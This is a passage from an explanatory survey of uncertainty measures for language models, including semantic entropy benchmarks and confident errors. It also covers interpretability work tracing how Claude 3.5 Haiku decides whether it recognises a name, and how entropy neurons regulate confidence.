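The models in the Nature study are now several generations old. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reran the test on one of them, Falcon 7B, and the results varied between datasets in ways the average conceals. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.831 on life sciences questions but only 0.665 on SQuAD. On the maths problems its AUROC was 0.698, lower than the 0.732 of ordinary entropy.

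*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared 16 uncertainty measures on newer models. The first test used 539 questions with exactly one right answer. Three of the measures had these AUROCs:

| Model | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy | Confidence the model stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.763 | 0.807 | 0.691 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.776 | 0.804 | 0.723 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.765 | 0.767 | 0.793 |
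| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.806 | 0.847 | 0.819 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.748 | 0.731 | 0.921 |

The average for semantic entropy is 0.791, almost the same as in 2024. But its lead over entropy on wordings has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.02, and without the correction for length the two are practically equal. One likely reason is that the models were prompted to give a short answer and nothing else, which left little room for different wordings.

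Asking GPT-4.1 how confident it was worked far better than semantic entropy. GPT-4.1 got only 28 of the 539 questions wrong, so its figures are less certain than the others, but the difference is large. Farquhar and colleagues had already noticed that P(True), which also relies on the model's own judgement, seemed to improve with model size.

OpenAI does not reveal token probabilities for the newer models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. The researchers did not test semantic entropy on them, although they could have used the discrete version. They did test several related measures that compare sampled answers. On questions with one right answer, the best of these ranked errors better than stated confidence did on both models. The advantage of asking a model for its confidence therefore does not seem to grow steadily with each generation.

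The strongest alternatives to semantic entropy often use the same samples in a different way. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested 21 methods and found that two, Deg and EigV, did best overall. Both use degrees of similarity between answers, so they do not require a judgement on whether two answers mean exactly the same thing. Deg is one minus the average similarity over all pairs, counting each answer's similarity to itself. For ten answers in groups of 6, 3 and 1, with similarity 1 within a group and 0 between groups, it equals 1 − (36 + 9 + 1)/100 = 0.54. With graded similarity, "1998" and "1 October 1998" could count as nearly the same. But Deg had no consistent advantage in *Why Don't You Know?*, where semantic entropy did slightly better on average on questions with one right answer.

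Other researchers have adapted semantic entropy. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) lists one version meant to correct semantic entropy's failures on long responses and another that estimates it from the activations behind a single answer, which avoids the extra computation of repeated sampling.

### What a high or low score explains

Suppose the model names G12D, and someone asks why it did not name G12C. If the semantic entropy is high, part of the answer is that the random seed determined the choice. The method confirms this by changing the seed, which changes the answer. This is a real reason, and it gives the person grounds not to look for a deeper one in the wording of the question or in the drug's chemistry.

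The seed is also a very limited reason, because it picks one of the answers the model makes likely but does not determine which answers are likely. To explain why G12D had a probability of 30% and insulin almost none, someone would have to find out what the model had learned about the drug and how it used that knowledge.

A low score means only that the model keeps giving the same answer. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B consistently named *The Gangster* as Walter Matthau's first film, although the correct answer in the dataset is *The Kentuckian*. *Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) argues that most uncertainty measures for language models have this weakness, because they measure whether a model's answers agree with one another, not whether they are correct. It describes the approach as a form of clustering that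 can give people a false sense of safety.

Consistency is still useful evidence when a question has exactly one right answer, as Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025). High entropy means that no answer has a very high probability, including the right one. If the largest group has 60%, the right answer has at most 60%. Low entropy means that nearly all the probability is on one answer, which could be right or wrong. It will usually be right if the model is accurate on average, because a model that was often confidently wrong would have a poor average. How reassuring low entropy is therefore depends on how accurate the model generally is on similar questions.

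### Errors made with high certainty

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for cases where a model knows the right answer but gives a wrong one with high certainty. They tested versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma with 7 to 27 billion parameters on trivia questions and Google searches:

1. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly six times out of six.
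2. They asked the same questions again after an introduction. In one version, a child wanted help with a school project. In another, a weaker student called Bob had to answer a clever friend's questions in a test, and the text contained a few deliberate spelling mistakes.
3. They collected the questions that the model now got wrong.
4. They measured its certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy. For each measure they chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers.

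The threshold classed between 10% and 40% of the errors as certain. Training a model to follow instructions increased the certainty of its errors. About 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.5 for the first token of the answer in the basic Mistral model, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-trained version. Errors by the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model were at least as certain as those by the 9-billion-parameter one.

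Some errors made with high certainty were inevitable, because no measure separates right and wrong answers perfectly. They are worth taking seriously because they recur. Simhi and colleagues compared the questions that led to such errors after the child's introduction with those that did so after the story about Bob. When they measured certainty with semantic entropy, 7 to 27% of the questions on at least one list were on both, depending on the model and dataset. For random selections of errors of the same size, the overlap was 3 to 11%. Errors made with high certainty are therefore more than noise, although most occurred with only one of the two introductions.

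The experiment also identifies a cause that semantic entropy misses. The introduction changed the answer, but every sample for the new prompt contained that introduction, so the samples could all give the same wrong answer. Asking the question in several different settings might have exposed the mistake. Explaining why the introduction had this effect would require examining the model's internals. Researchers examining Claude 3.5 Haiku's internals have traced some of its invented answers to a circuit that recognises familiar names.

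Simhi and colleagues excluded errors that a model makes because it has learned something false. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) calls any false answer in which a model has unusually high confidence a "delusion", and reports that delusions are harder to correct than ordinary hallucinations, even with evidence against them. Repeated sampling is unlikely to reveal them, because a model that has learned a false answer will tend to repeat it.

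### Questions with several answers or several meanings

Many questions have more than one right answer. For example, metformin, sulfonylureas or DPP-4 inhibitors could each answer the question of which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. A model with the relevant knowledge may name different drugs in different samples, so its semantic entropy will be high even though its answers are correct.

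Tomov and colleagues describe this with two probability distributions over meanings, the model's own, p, and the true one, p*:

total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p), where KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p* log₂(p*/p)

The first term is the data uncertainty, which is zero if only one answer is right. The second is the model's error, which is zero only if p equals p*. Suppose a model asked to name a princess in the film *Frozen* says Elsa half the time and Anna half the time. The error is zero if both answers are right and equally common, but 1 bit if only Elsa is right. The model's output is the same in both cases, so no formula applied to the output alone can distinguish them. Tomov and colleagues prove this for every possible output, which means more samples would not help.

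They then tested several methods on 468 and 2,553 questions from two new datasets, where most questions have several valid answers. They estimated p* by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the important words of the question. Their score works like AUROC, but measures how well a method ranks questions by the size of the model's error. Across six models, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, where each question has one right answer, but only 0.52 to 0.59 and 0.57 to 0.67 on the two new datasets. An ensemble of three different language models scored at least 0.85 on TriviaQA and between 0.50 and 0.60 on the new datasets.

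These results are slightly harsher on models than most users would need. The three components of the fire triangle are heat, fuel and oxygen, and Wikipedia mentions them about equally often. A model that always answered "heat" would be right every time, yet it would count as badly mistaken because its answers did not match those frequencies. The researchers showed that other ways of counting gave similar distributions, but they did not show that a good model should reproduce those distributions.

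*Why Don't You Know?* used a more practical standard, under which any valid answer counts as correct. The researchers rewrote each of their 539 questions to have several right answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." If a model divides its answers equally among N valid ones, its semantic entropy is log₂ N, so a model that named eight suitable desert animals equally often would score 3 bits without making a mistake. On the rewritten questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.847 to 0.648 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.731 to 0.620 for GPT-4.1, but hardly changed for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The researchers suggest that smaller models may know only one valid answer and repeat it, whereas larger ones know several. If so, semantic entropy will become less reliable on such questions as models learn more.

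Questions with missing information cause the opposite problem. For a third set, the researchers removed a detail needed to answer each question, producing questions like "When was that building constructed?" The five models had no instruction to ask for clarification. Three never did, and the highest rate was 3.5%. Their answers tended to follow one interpretation consistently, so uncertainty was usually lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

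Moving the threshold cannot correct a score that is too high for the first kind of question and too low for the second. Telling the system which questions are ambiguous might help. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding a signal for ambiguity improved error prediction for every model, dataset and uncertainty measure tested. But training its models required questions that people had already labelled as ambiguous or clear, and many subjects have no such labels.

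### Splitting the uncertainty into three sources

A system that knew why a model was uncertain could respond appropriately. It could ask the user to clarify an unclear question, look up a missing fact, or make the choice of tokens less random. Taparia and colleagues tried to measure these three sources separately, by varying one part of the process at a time and calculating the semantic entropy of the resulting answers:

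- Ambiguous input: another model rephrases the question in five ways, and the original model gives its likeliest answer to each.
- Missing knowledge: researchers make five versions of the model by training a small set of additional weights from different random seeds. Each version gives its likeliest answer to the same question.
- Random decoding: the original model answers the same question five times with ordinary random sampling.

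They tested how well each measure detected wrong answers to trivia questions and to school maths problems from a dataset called GSM8K. The AUROCs were:

| Questions | Model | Ambiguous input | Missing knowledge | Random decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| Trivia | Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| Maths | Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| Maths | Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

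On trivia, input uncertainty and decoding uncertainty were both useful, and more so together. 17% of answers were wrong when both were low, compared with 83% when both were high. On maths, none of the measures worked well, and two were worse than guessing for Gemma. Taparia and colleagues suggest that the models' maths mistakes come from confident but faulty reasoning.

The measure of missing knowledge performed at chance on trivia, where missing knowledge should be the most common cause of error. A likely explanation is that the five versions repeated the same mistakes, because they shared all the original weights and each had only one pass of light additional training. The three separately developed models that Tomov and colleagues combined scored much higher on trivia, at 0.85 to 0.87.

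The label "ambiguous input" is also questionable, because the measure detects sensitivity to phrasing. Taparia and colleagues illustrate it with the question of which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993. The question's input uncertainty was 0.72 because the answer changed with the phrasing, but nothing important is missing from the question, so asking the user to clarify it would be pointless. Conversely, if a question is unclear, every faithful rephrasing will be unclear too, and the input uncertainty will be zero if the model always interprets them the same way.

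Random decoding raises a deeper problem, because measuring it is essentially the same as computing ordinary semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues interpreted variation between samples as a sign that the model lacked knowledge, whereas Taparia and colleagues attribute it to the sampling. Sampling can produce different answers only if the model gives several of them a substantial probability. Always choosing the most likely tokens would remove the variation without adding to the model's knowledge, though it would sometimes still help. For example, Gemma 3 27B correctly named John Astin as the voice of Gomez in a cartoon of *The Addams Family* when it chose the most likely tokens, but sometimes named Ted Cassidy when it sampled at random.

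The split also omits questions with several valid answers. A model asked to name a desert animal would produce varied samples, which the split would class as random decoding although nothing needs fixing. *Why Don't You Know?* treats such questions as a separate source of uncertainty, while Ou and colleagues instead divide uncertainty into input, parameters, token probabilities and decoding.

*A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) argues that any analysis must specify which parts of the process it holds fixed and which it varies. Doing so can avoid some of this confusion. The three measures are clear by this standard, since they record how much the answers change when researchers rephrase the question, retrain a small part of the model, or sample again. The difficulty comes from treating each kind of variation as evidence of a particular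 cause.

Taparia and colleagues acknowledge that the three sources affect one another and that the measures do not add up to a total, unlike data and model uncertainty in an ensemble. Their paper also gives two different rules for deciding whether an answer was correct, word overlap and mutual entailment, which is a reason for some caution about the exact AUROCs. Most importantly, they did not test the remedies. If the labels are right, looking up facts should help most on questions with high knowledge uncertainty, and clarification most on those with high input uncertainty. Applying each remedy to each group of questions could test this.

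## How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether it knows a name

High semantic entropy can show that a model is guessing, but not why it guessed instead of admitting that it did not know. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it which sport Michael Jordan plays and, in a separate prompt, which sport Michael Batkin plays. It answered "Basketball" to the first. For Michael Batkin, an invented name, it apologised and said it could not find a record of such a person.

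The model does not always decline to answer. When the researchers gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, it continued with "Pickleball". A model trained to continue text has to name some sport. Further training taught it to decline when it acts as an assistant, so the researchers expected to find a mechanism that suppresses the guess.

### Building an attribution graph

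They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps from one prompt to one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method:

1. Researchers replace the model's MLPs with more readable parts. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts what the MLPs will output, using a small number of active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 are active on an average token.
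2. They add what the features miss. The transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7% on a normalised scale. For each prompt, the researchers put the missing part back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed.
3. They calculate each feature's direct effect on every later feature and on the output.
4. They prune the graph, keeping the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output.
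5. They label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand into "supernodes", and test the resulting account by changing those features in the original model.

The third step is simple because the input to each feature is now a plain sum. The direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w is the weight of the connection on this prompt. Suppose a feature for declining to answer receives +3 from features that respond to any chat and +2 from a feature for unfamiliar names. Its total input is 5, so it becomes active. On another prompt, the unfamiliar-name feature is silent, and a feature for familiar names has an activation of 2 and a weight of −2. The total is then 3 − 4 = −1, and the feature for declining stays off. (These numbers are invented.)

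Pruning is necessary because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To account for indirect effects, the software rescales the inputs to each node so that their sizes add up to one, then multiplies the values along each path. If a feature supplies half the input to a second feature, and the second supplies 80% of the input to an output, the first has an influence of 0.4 on the output through that path. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%, but hundreds of nodes may remain.

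With the error nodes included, the replacement's output matches the original model's exactly by construction. The match is therefore no evidence that the two work in the same way, which is why the last step is essential. In a general check, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of switching the first one off in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so a graph is a good source of hypotheses, but they still need to be tested.

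### From a default refusal to an answer

For the question about Batkin, Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from "I", the first token of the apology, and found two competing paths. Features related to sport promoted the names of sports, while a group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer" promoted the apology, which the model gave. In other texts, the "can't answer" features are active when an assistant challenges the premise of a question or explains that it lacks information.

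These features received input mainly from two sources. One was a set of features that are active in almost any conversation between a person and an assistant, so the model appears to tend to decline by default. The other was a group of features labelled "unknown name", which the name itself and a general feature for first names had activated. This suggests that the model also treats names as unfamiliar by default.

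The question about Jordan activated features specific to Michael Jordan, which activated another group labelled "known answer". Both groups suppressed the "can't answer" features, which allowed the model to answer. Two other paths promoted "basketball", one from the Jordan features and a general one that promotes any sport when a question contains the word "sport". Ameisen and colleagues found a similar pair of paths in a smaller, 18-layer model. Suppressing either path greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but had much less effect on the other path.

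This is a contrastive explanation of the kind philosophers have described. The model declined the question about Batkin but not the one about Jordan because nothing in the Batkin prompt activated the "known answer" features strongly enough to overcome the default of declining.

The "unknown name" features respond consistently to surnames, and someone who saw only the texts that activate them might have labelled them "surname". The researchers chose "unknown name" because of how the features connect to others in the graph, so the label is wrong if they misread the graph.

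### Switching the features on and off

The researchers fixed their labels and groups before they ran the interventions, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. They then multiplied the activations of each group by a positive or negative factor. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these probabilities for the start of the reply:

| Name in the question | Features changed | Factor | Most likely replies |
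|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | – | Refusal 99.7% |
| Batkin | Known answer | +5 | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, refusal 9% |
| Batkin | Can't answer | −10 | Chess 39%, tennis 11.5% |
| Batkin | Unknown name | −20 | Chess 88%, refusal 1% |
| Jordan | None | – | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | Known answer | −20 | Words such as "Hypothetical" 91% |
| Jordan | Can't answer | +20 | Refusal 54%, basketball 34% |
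| Jordan | Unknown name | +20 | Basketball 99% |

As predicted, all three interventions on the Batkin question made the model stop declining to answer and name a sport, usually chess. Promoting the "known answer" features also reduced the other two groups to about a third or less of their usual activation, as expected from the graph.

The results for Jordan are more mixed. In the graph, "unknown name" features promote "can't answer" features, so activating them should have made the model decline to answer. It kept answering "Basketball", and stronger steering broke the model before it produced a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the graph captures only part of the mechanism, but say failures like this were uncommon in their case studies.

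The factors are also large. Setting the "can't answer" features to 20 times their baseline raised the probability of a refusal to only 54%. Hewitt's steering vector produced different behaviours at different strengths, so such results should be read with care. An intervention this strong shows that the features can affect the reply, but it is weaker evidence of how much they contribute in ordinary use.

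### A familiar name and a false answer

The same mechanism suggests how a model might invent an answer without any intervention. If a name is familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, the model will answer even when it doesn't know the particular fact.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by asking the model to name a paper by a given researcher. When asked about Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, the model declined, and none of the "known answer" features were active. When the researchers raised these features to +5, the model described Batson as the author of several papers but still gave no title. At +15, it described him as an American author and invented a work called "The Batson Principle".

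For Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, though less so than for Jordan. As the researchers suppressed these features more strongly, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, until the model declined to name a paper. This supports the idea that the model had answered because the name was familiar.

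It is less clear that the model lacked the fact. In a longer version of its reply, shown alongside the interventions, the model corrects itself and names a 2015 paper on image descriptions that Karpathy did co-author. The model may have had a right answer available and produced a more famous title first. If so, the circuit explains why it answered at all, but not why it gave a wrong title.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, calls this kind of error a "misfire" of the known-answer circuit. Lindsey and colleagues claim only that some of the model's invented answers have this cause. The evidence for a natural misfire is this one example, which is not enough to estimate how many do.

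### Similar features in Gemma and Llama

Four months earlier, another group's paper, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), had reported related features in two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The group repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They searched existing sparse autoencoders for features that distinguish names a model knows from names it does not, but did not trace individual answers.

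They took 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata, and asked each model about their attributes, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. A name counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers discarded the rest. For each feature, they then calculated

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

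with the order reversed for features that detect unknown names. They looked for features whose lowest score across the four categories was as high as possible. A feature that scored 0.9 for players but 0.1 for songs would lose to one that scored 0.6 for everything.

The best features were in the middle layers and worked across all four categories. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". In another test, 283 songs released after the models' training data ended activated the "unknown" features more often and the "known" features less often, as expected if the features track what a model has learned.

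Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of each model on 100 questions about unknown names. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the "unknown" direction made the model refuse almost 100% of the time in every category. Changing the model's weights so that no component could write in that direction made refusals much rarer. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent an answer about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in the two larger models.

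The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma, before its training as a chat assistant, yet their features affected whether the chat version declined to answer. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training reused an existing ability to recognise names. This fits Claude's behaviour, since it guessed "Pickleball" without the chat formatting but declined to answer when the formatting was present.

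The researchers also intervened strongly, adding a vector about twice as large as the whole residual stream at that layer. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player unknown to the model. At steering strengths of 200 to 400, it declined to answer. At 500, within the range the researchers used, it described Barnhorst as a professional soccer player.

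Ferrando and colleagues also studied the behaviour of attention heads, which the graphs for Claude omit. To answer a question about a player, a transformer has to move information from the player's name to the end of the prompt, and certain attention heads do this. In Gemma, those heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even when the name was familiar, and adding the "known" direction increased it. An unrecognised name may therefore affect the model's answer in two ways, by promoting a refusal and by reducing the retrieval of facts.

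The same features had only a slight effect when the researchers asked Gemma directly whether it was sure it knew a name. It tended to answer "yes" even for unknown names. Steering with the "known" direction shifted its answers further towards "yes", and steering with the "unknown" direction on familiar names shifted them towards "no".

The study is good evidence that models other than Claude also have features for familiar and unfamiliar names. Ferrando and colleagues did not trace a default refusal or show what suppresses it, so the study does not replicate the full circuit. Other groups can now look for the circuit in open models with the software announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list implementations that cover versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

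### The same questions with an uncertainty score

The probabilities in Anthropic's experiments allow a rough comparison with entropy, an uncertainty measure based on the model's output. The entropy of the first token is under 0.05 bits both when the model answers "Basketball" and when it declines the question about Batkin. From the entropy alone, a reader could not tell that the model recognised the name in the first case but not in the second.

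When the researchers promoted the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the probabilities spread over several sports and the entropy rose to at least 2.1 bits. An uncertainty score is most useful in a case like this, because it would show a user that the model had no firm answer. Grouping the replies by meaning would hardly change the score, since they are all single words.

Suppressing the "unknown name" features led the model to put 88% probability on chess, and the entropy may have been as low as 0.8 bits. Batkin does not exist, so chess is as unfounded here as in the other case, but the lower entropy would be a weaker warning. The circuit explains both made-up answers as the loss of the default refusal.

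A person who knows the circuit can also predict the effect of changing the "known answer" features, which no one could do from an entropy score. The researchers made such predictions before most of their experiments.

The Karpathy question would be a more realistic test. Semantic entropy would expose the error only if the title varied between samples, and Lindsey and colleagues did not report repeated samples for this question.

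The score's main advantage is that software can calculate it automatically. According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human work, even for prompts with only tens of words.

Internal features can also serve as an uncertainty score that takes little compute. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that was more active just before wrong answers than before right ones. In other texts, it responds to undisclosed or unknown information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. The feature detected errors with an AUROC of 0.732 before the model began its answer. Semantic entropy averaged a higher 0.79 in the *Nature* study, but the studies used different models and questions, so the two figures do not show which method is better.

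### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successes, which they describe as a biased sample. They offer each example as proof that a mechanism exists in a particular case, which does not require a high success rate. But someone, such as a patient or customer, who wants to know why a model gave a specific answer cannot switch to a prompt that is easier to explain.

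The error nodes are a larger problem for this circuit than for most. The transcoder is less likely to have learned features for obscure names and unusual wording, so error nodes can dominate the graph on such prompts. Yet obscure names are where we most want to know why a model answers or declines. Even the graphs the researchers chose to publish include significant contributions from error nodes.

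An experiment on the 18-layer model suggests how much these nodes can matter. Ameisen and colleagues ran its transcoder without correcting for errors, on prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. The transcoder and the original model agreed on the most likely next token only half the time.

Researchers also have to group features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that manual grouping is subjective and probably loses information. Their main safeguards were fixing the groups before the interventions and publishing interactive graphs that let readers inspect individual features.

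It is also difficult to explain why a model does not do something. A graph contains only active features, so the graph for an answer does not show why the model did not refuse. The researchers found the suppression of the "can't answer" features by comparing two nearly identical prompts, one with a known name and one with an invented name. For many questions, nobody will have a suitable second prompt.

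The original graphs also show what information attention moved, but not why the model attended to one word and not another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Anthropic method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds those interactions to the graphs.

Lindsey and colleagues expect better methods to replace the cross-layer transcoder. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features did better than neurons on every measure they used. Arora and colleagues have since built small neuron circuits, which make neurons a more serious alternative. Neurons belong to the original model, so a graph made from them would need neither a replacement for the MLPs nor error nodes to correct that replacement.

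### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit may pass every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or it could check for each input without the other and combine the results.

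The researchers first looked for every part of the network that could do the task on its own, and found 85 such circuits. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. Each circuit allowed about 536 interpretations on average, so there were more than 45,000 explanations in total for a network that computes one of the simplest functions in logic.

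Interventions did not settle which algorithm the network used. In a second search, the researchers started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold their intermediate results. A match counted only if changing those neurons always had the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. Both algorithms passed, and the search found 159 ways to match one or the other to the network.

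The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to about 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though not beyond four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

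These networks are very different from Claude, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. XOR has only four possible inputs, so researchers have few chances to rule out a wrong explanation, whereas they can test a language model on as many prompts as they like. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer language model an abbreviated form of the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to" and built two graphs. The graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. With the cross-layer transcoder, the chain collapsed into features in the first layer. The second graph is easier to read, but it hides a process in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other. If that process also occurs in the original model, the simpler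 graph misrepresents how the model works.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who wants to prevent invented answers needs an account that predicts the effect of an intervention, and several accounts could do that equally well. Méloux and colleagues consider it reasonable to accept more than one such account, and compare this to the two standard formulations of classical mechanics, which make identical predictions from different starting points. Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to know what caused a particular answer. Preferring the smallest circuit would not be enough, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments.

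The "known answer" features in the known-name circuit can be read in at least two ways. They might represent that the model has the relevant fact, or only that the name is familiar. The Jordan and Batkin examples fit both readings, because Jordan's name is familiar and the model has the fact about his sport, while neither is true of Batkin. Ferrando and colleagues' categories do not separate the readings either, since a name counted as known only if the model also had facts about it. The Karpathy example favours familiarity, and Lindsey and colleagues lean towards that explanation for the false answer. A stronger test would compare famous people about whom the model lacks the requested fact with obscure people about whom it reliably has it. If the features track familiarity, they should be more active for the famous people, even though the model can answer only the questions about the obscure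 ones.

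## How a language model produces and uses its own confidence

People calculate an entropy score after a model has computed its probabilities, so the score cannot cause the output. But a model may also have confidence signals among its activations, and researchers can test their effect by intervening. If lowering such a signal makes the model decline a question that it would otherwise answer, then "it declined because it was unsure" is a causal explanation, like the one based on the known-name circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Internal signals of this kind are the best case for the idea that uncertainty can explain behaviour.

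### Entropy neurons

A model's output probabilities depend on the gaps between its logits. A neuron that shrinks every logit by the same factor therefore makes the model less confident without favouring any token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows how a few neurons in the last layer do this.

Earlier researchers had noticed these "entropy neurons" in OpenAI's GPT-2 models because the neurons have an unusual combination of large output weights and little effect on any token's score relative to the others. Training penalises large weights, so neurons that keep them are probably doing something useful.

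They work through the normalisation step just before the final matrix. Leaving out some learned constants, this step is:

logits = W_U × (x − mean(x)) / std(x)

Here x is the final residual stream, std(x) is the standard deviation of its entries, and W_U is the final matrix. In GPT-2 Small, x has 768 entries, and about a dozen directions have almost no effect on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively in those directions. Their output increases the magnitude of x and so increases std(x). The normalisation then divides the rest of x by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits.

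Suppose the part of x that affects the logits has a length of 10, and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to it. The total length becomes √(10² + 17.3²) = 20, twice what it was, so every logit halves:

| Entropy neuron | Logits of tokens A, B and C | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.64 bits |
| Active | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.20 bits |

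Token A is still the most likely, but the model gives it a lower probability. The loss for a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token is A, the model was right, and the neuron raises the loss slightly, from 0.21 to 0.59 bits. If it is C, the model was confidently wrong, and the neuron lowers the loss by a larger amount, from 5.98 to 3.47 bits.

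To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured the change in the loss, first letting std(x) respond and then holding it fixed. Holding std(x) fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For entropy neurons, it removed about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, so normalisation explains much less of these neurons' effect in those models.

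*Confidence Regulation Neurons* also suggests that the unused directions come from dropout during training. Two versions of a small Pythia model differed only in whether training had used dropout, and the version with dropout had about ten directions with a much weaker effect on the logits. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) provides independent evidence for the role of normalisation. Removing normalisation from GPT-2 models disabled the entropy neurons, and the models became overconfident.

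### Hedging on repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues then looked at when a model uses these neurons. They gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of ordinary text followed by the same 100 tokens again. During the second copy, attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence of the current token and make the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. The model's predictions become much more accurate and confident.

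Several entropy neurons also changed their activation during the second copy. When the researchers kept the most important one's activation from rising above its first-copy average, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%, which showed that the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. Disabling the strongest induction head greatly reduced the neuron's activation, and disabling two more brought it close to its first-copy level. In natural text that happened to repeat a six-token phrase, limiting the neuron had a smaller effect, reducing entropy by up to 20%.

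This is a causal explanation of a model's uncertainty, running from the repeated text through the induction heads and the entropy neuron to the flatter distribution. It explains why the model gave its top token a probability of, say, 67% and not 87%. The induction heads, not the entropy neuron, explain why that token ranked first.

In practice the separation is not perfect. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studied cases where a prompt conflicts with what a model learned in training. Switching off entropy neurons changed which source the model relied on, and did so more often than switching off random sets of neurons. If two answers are nearly tied, even a small direct effect on the logits could decide between them.

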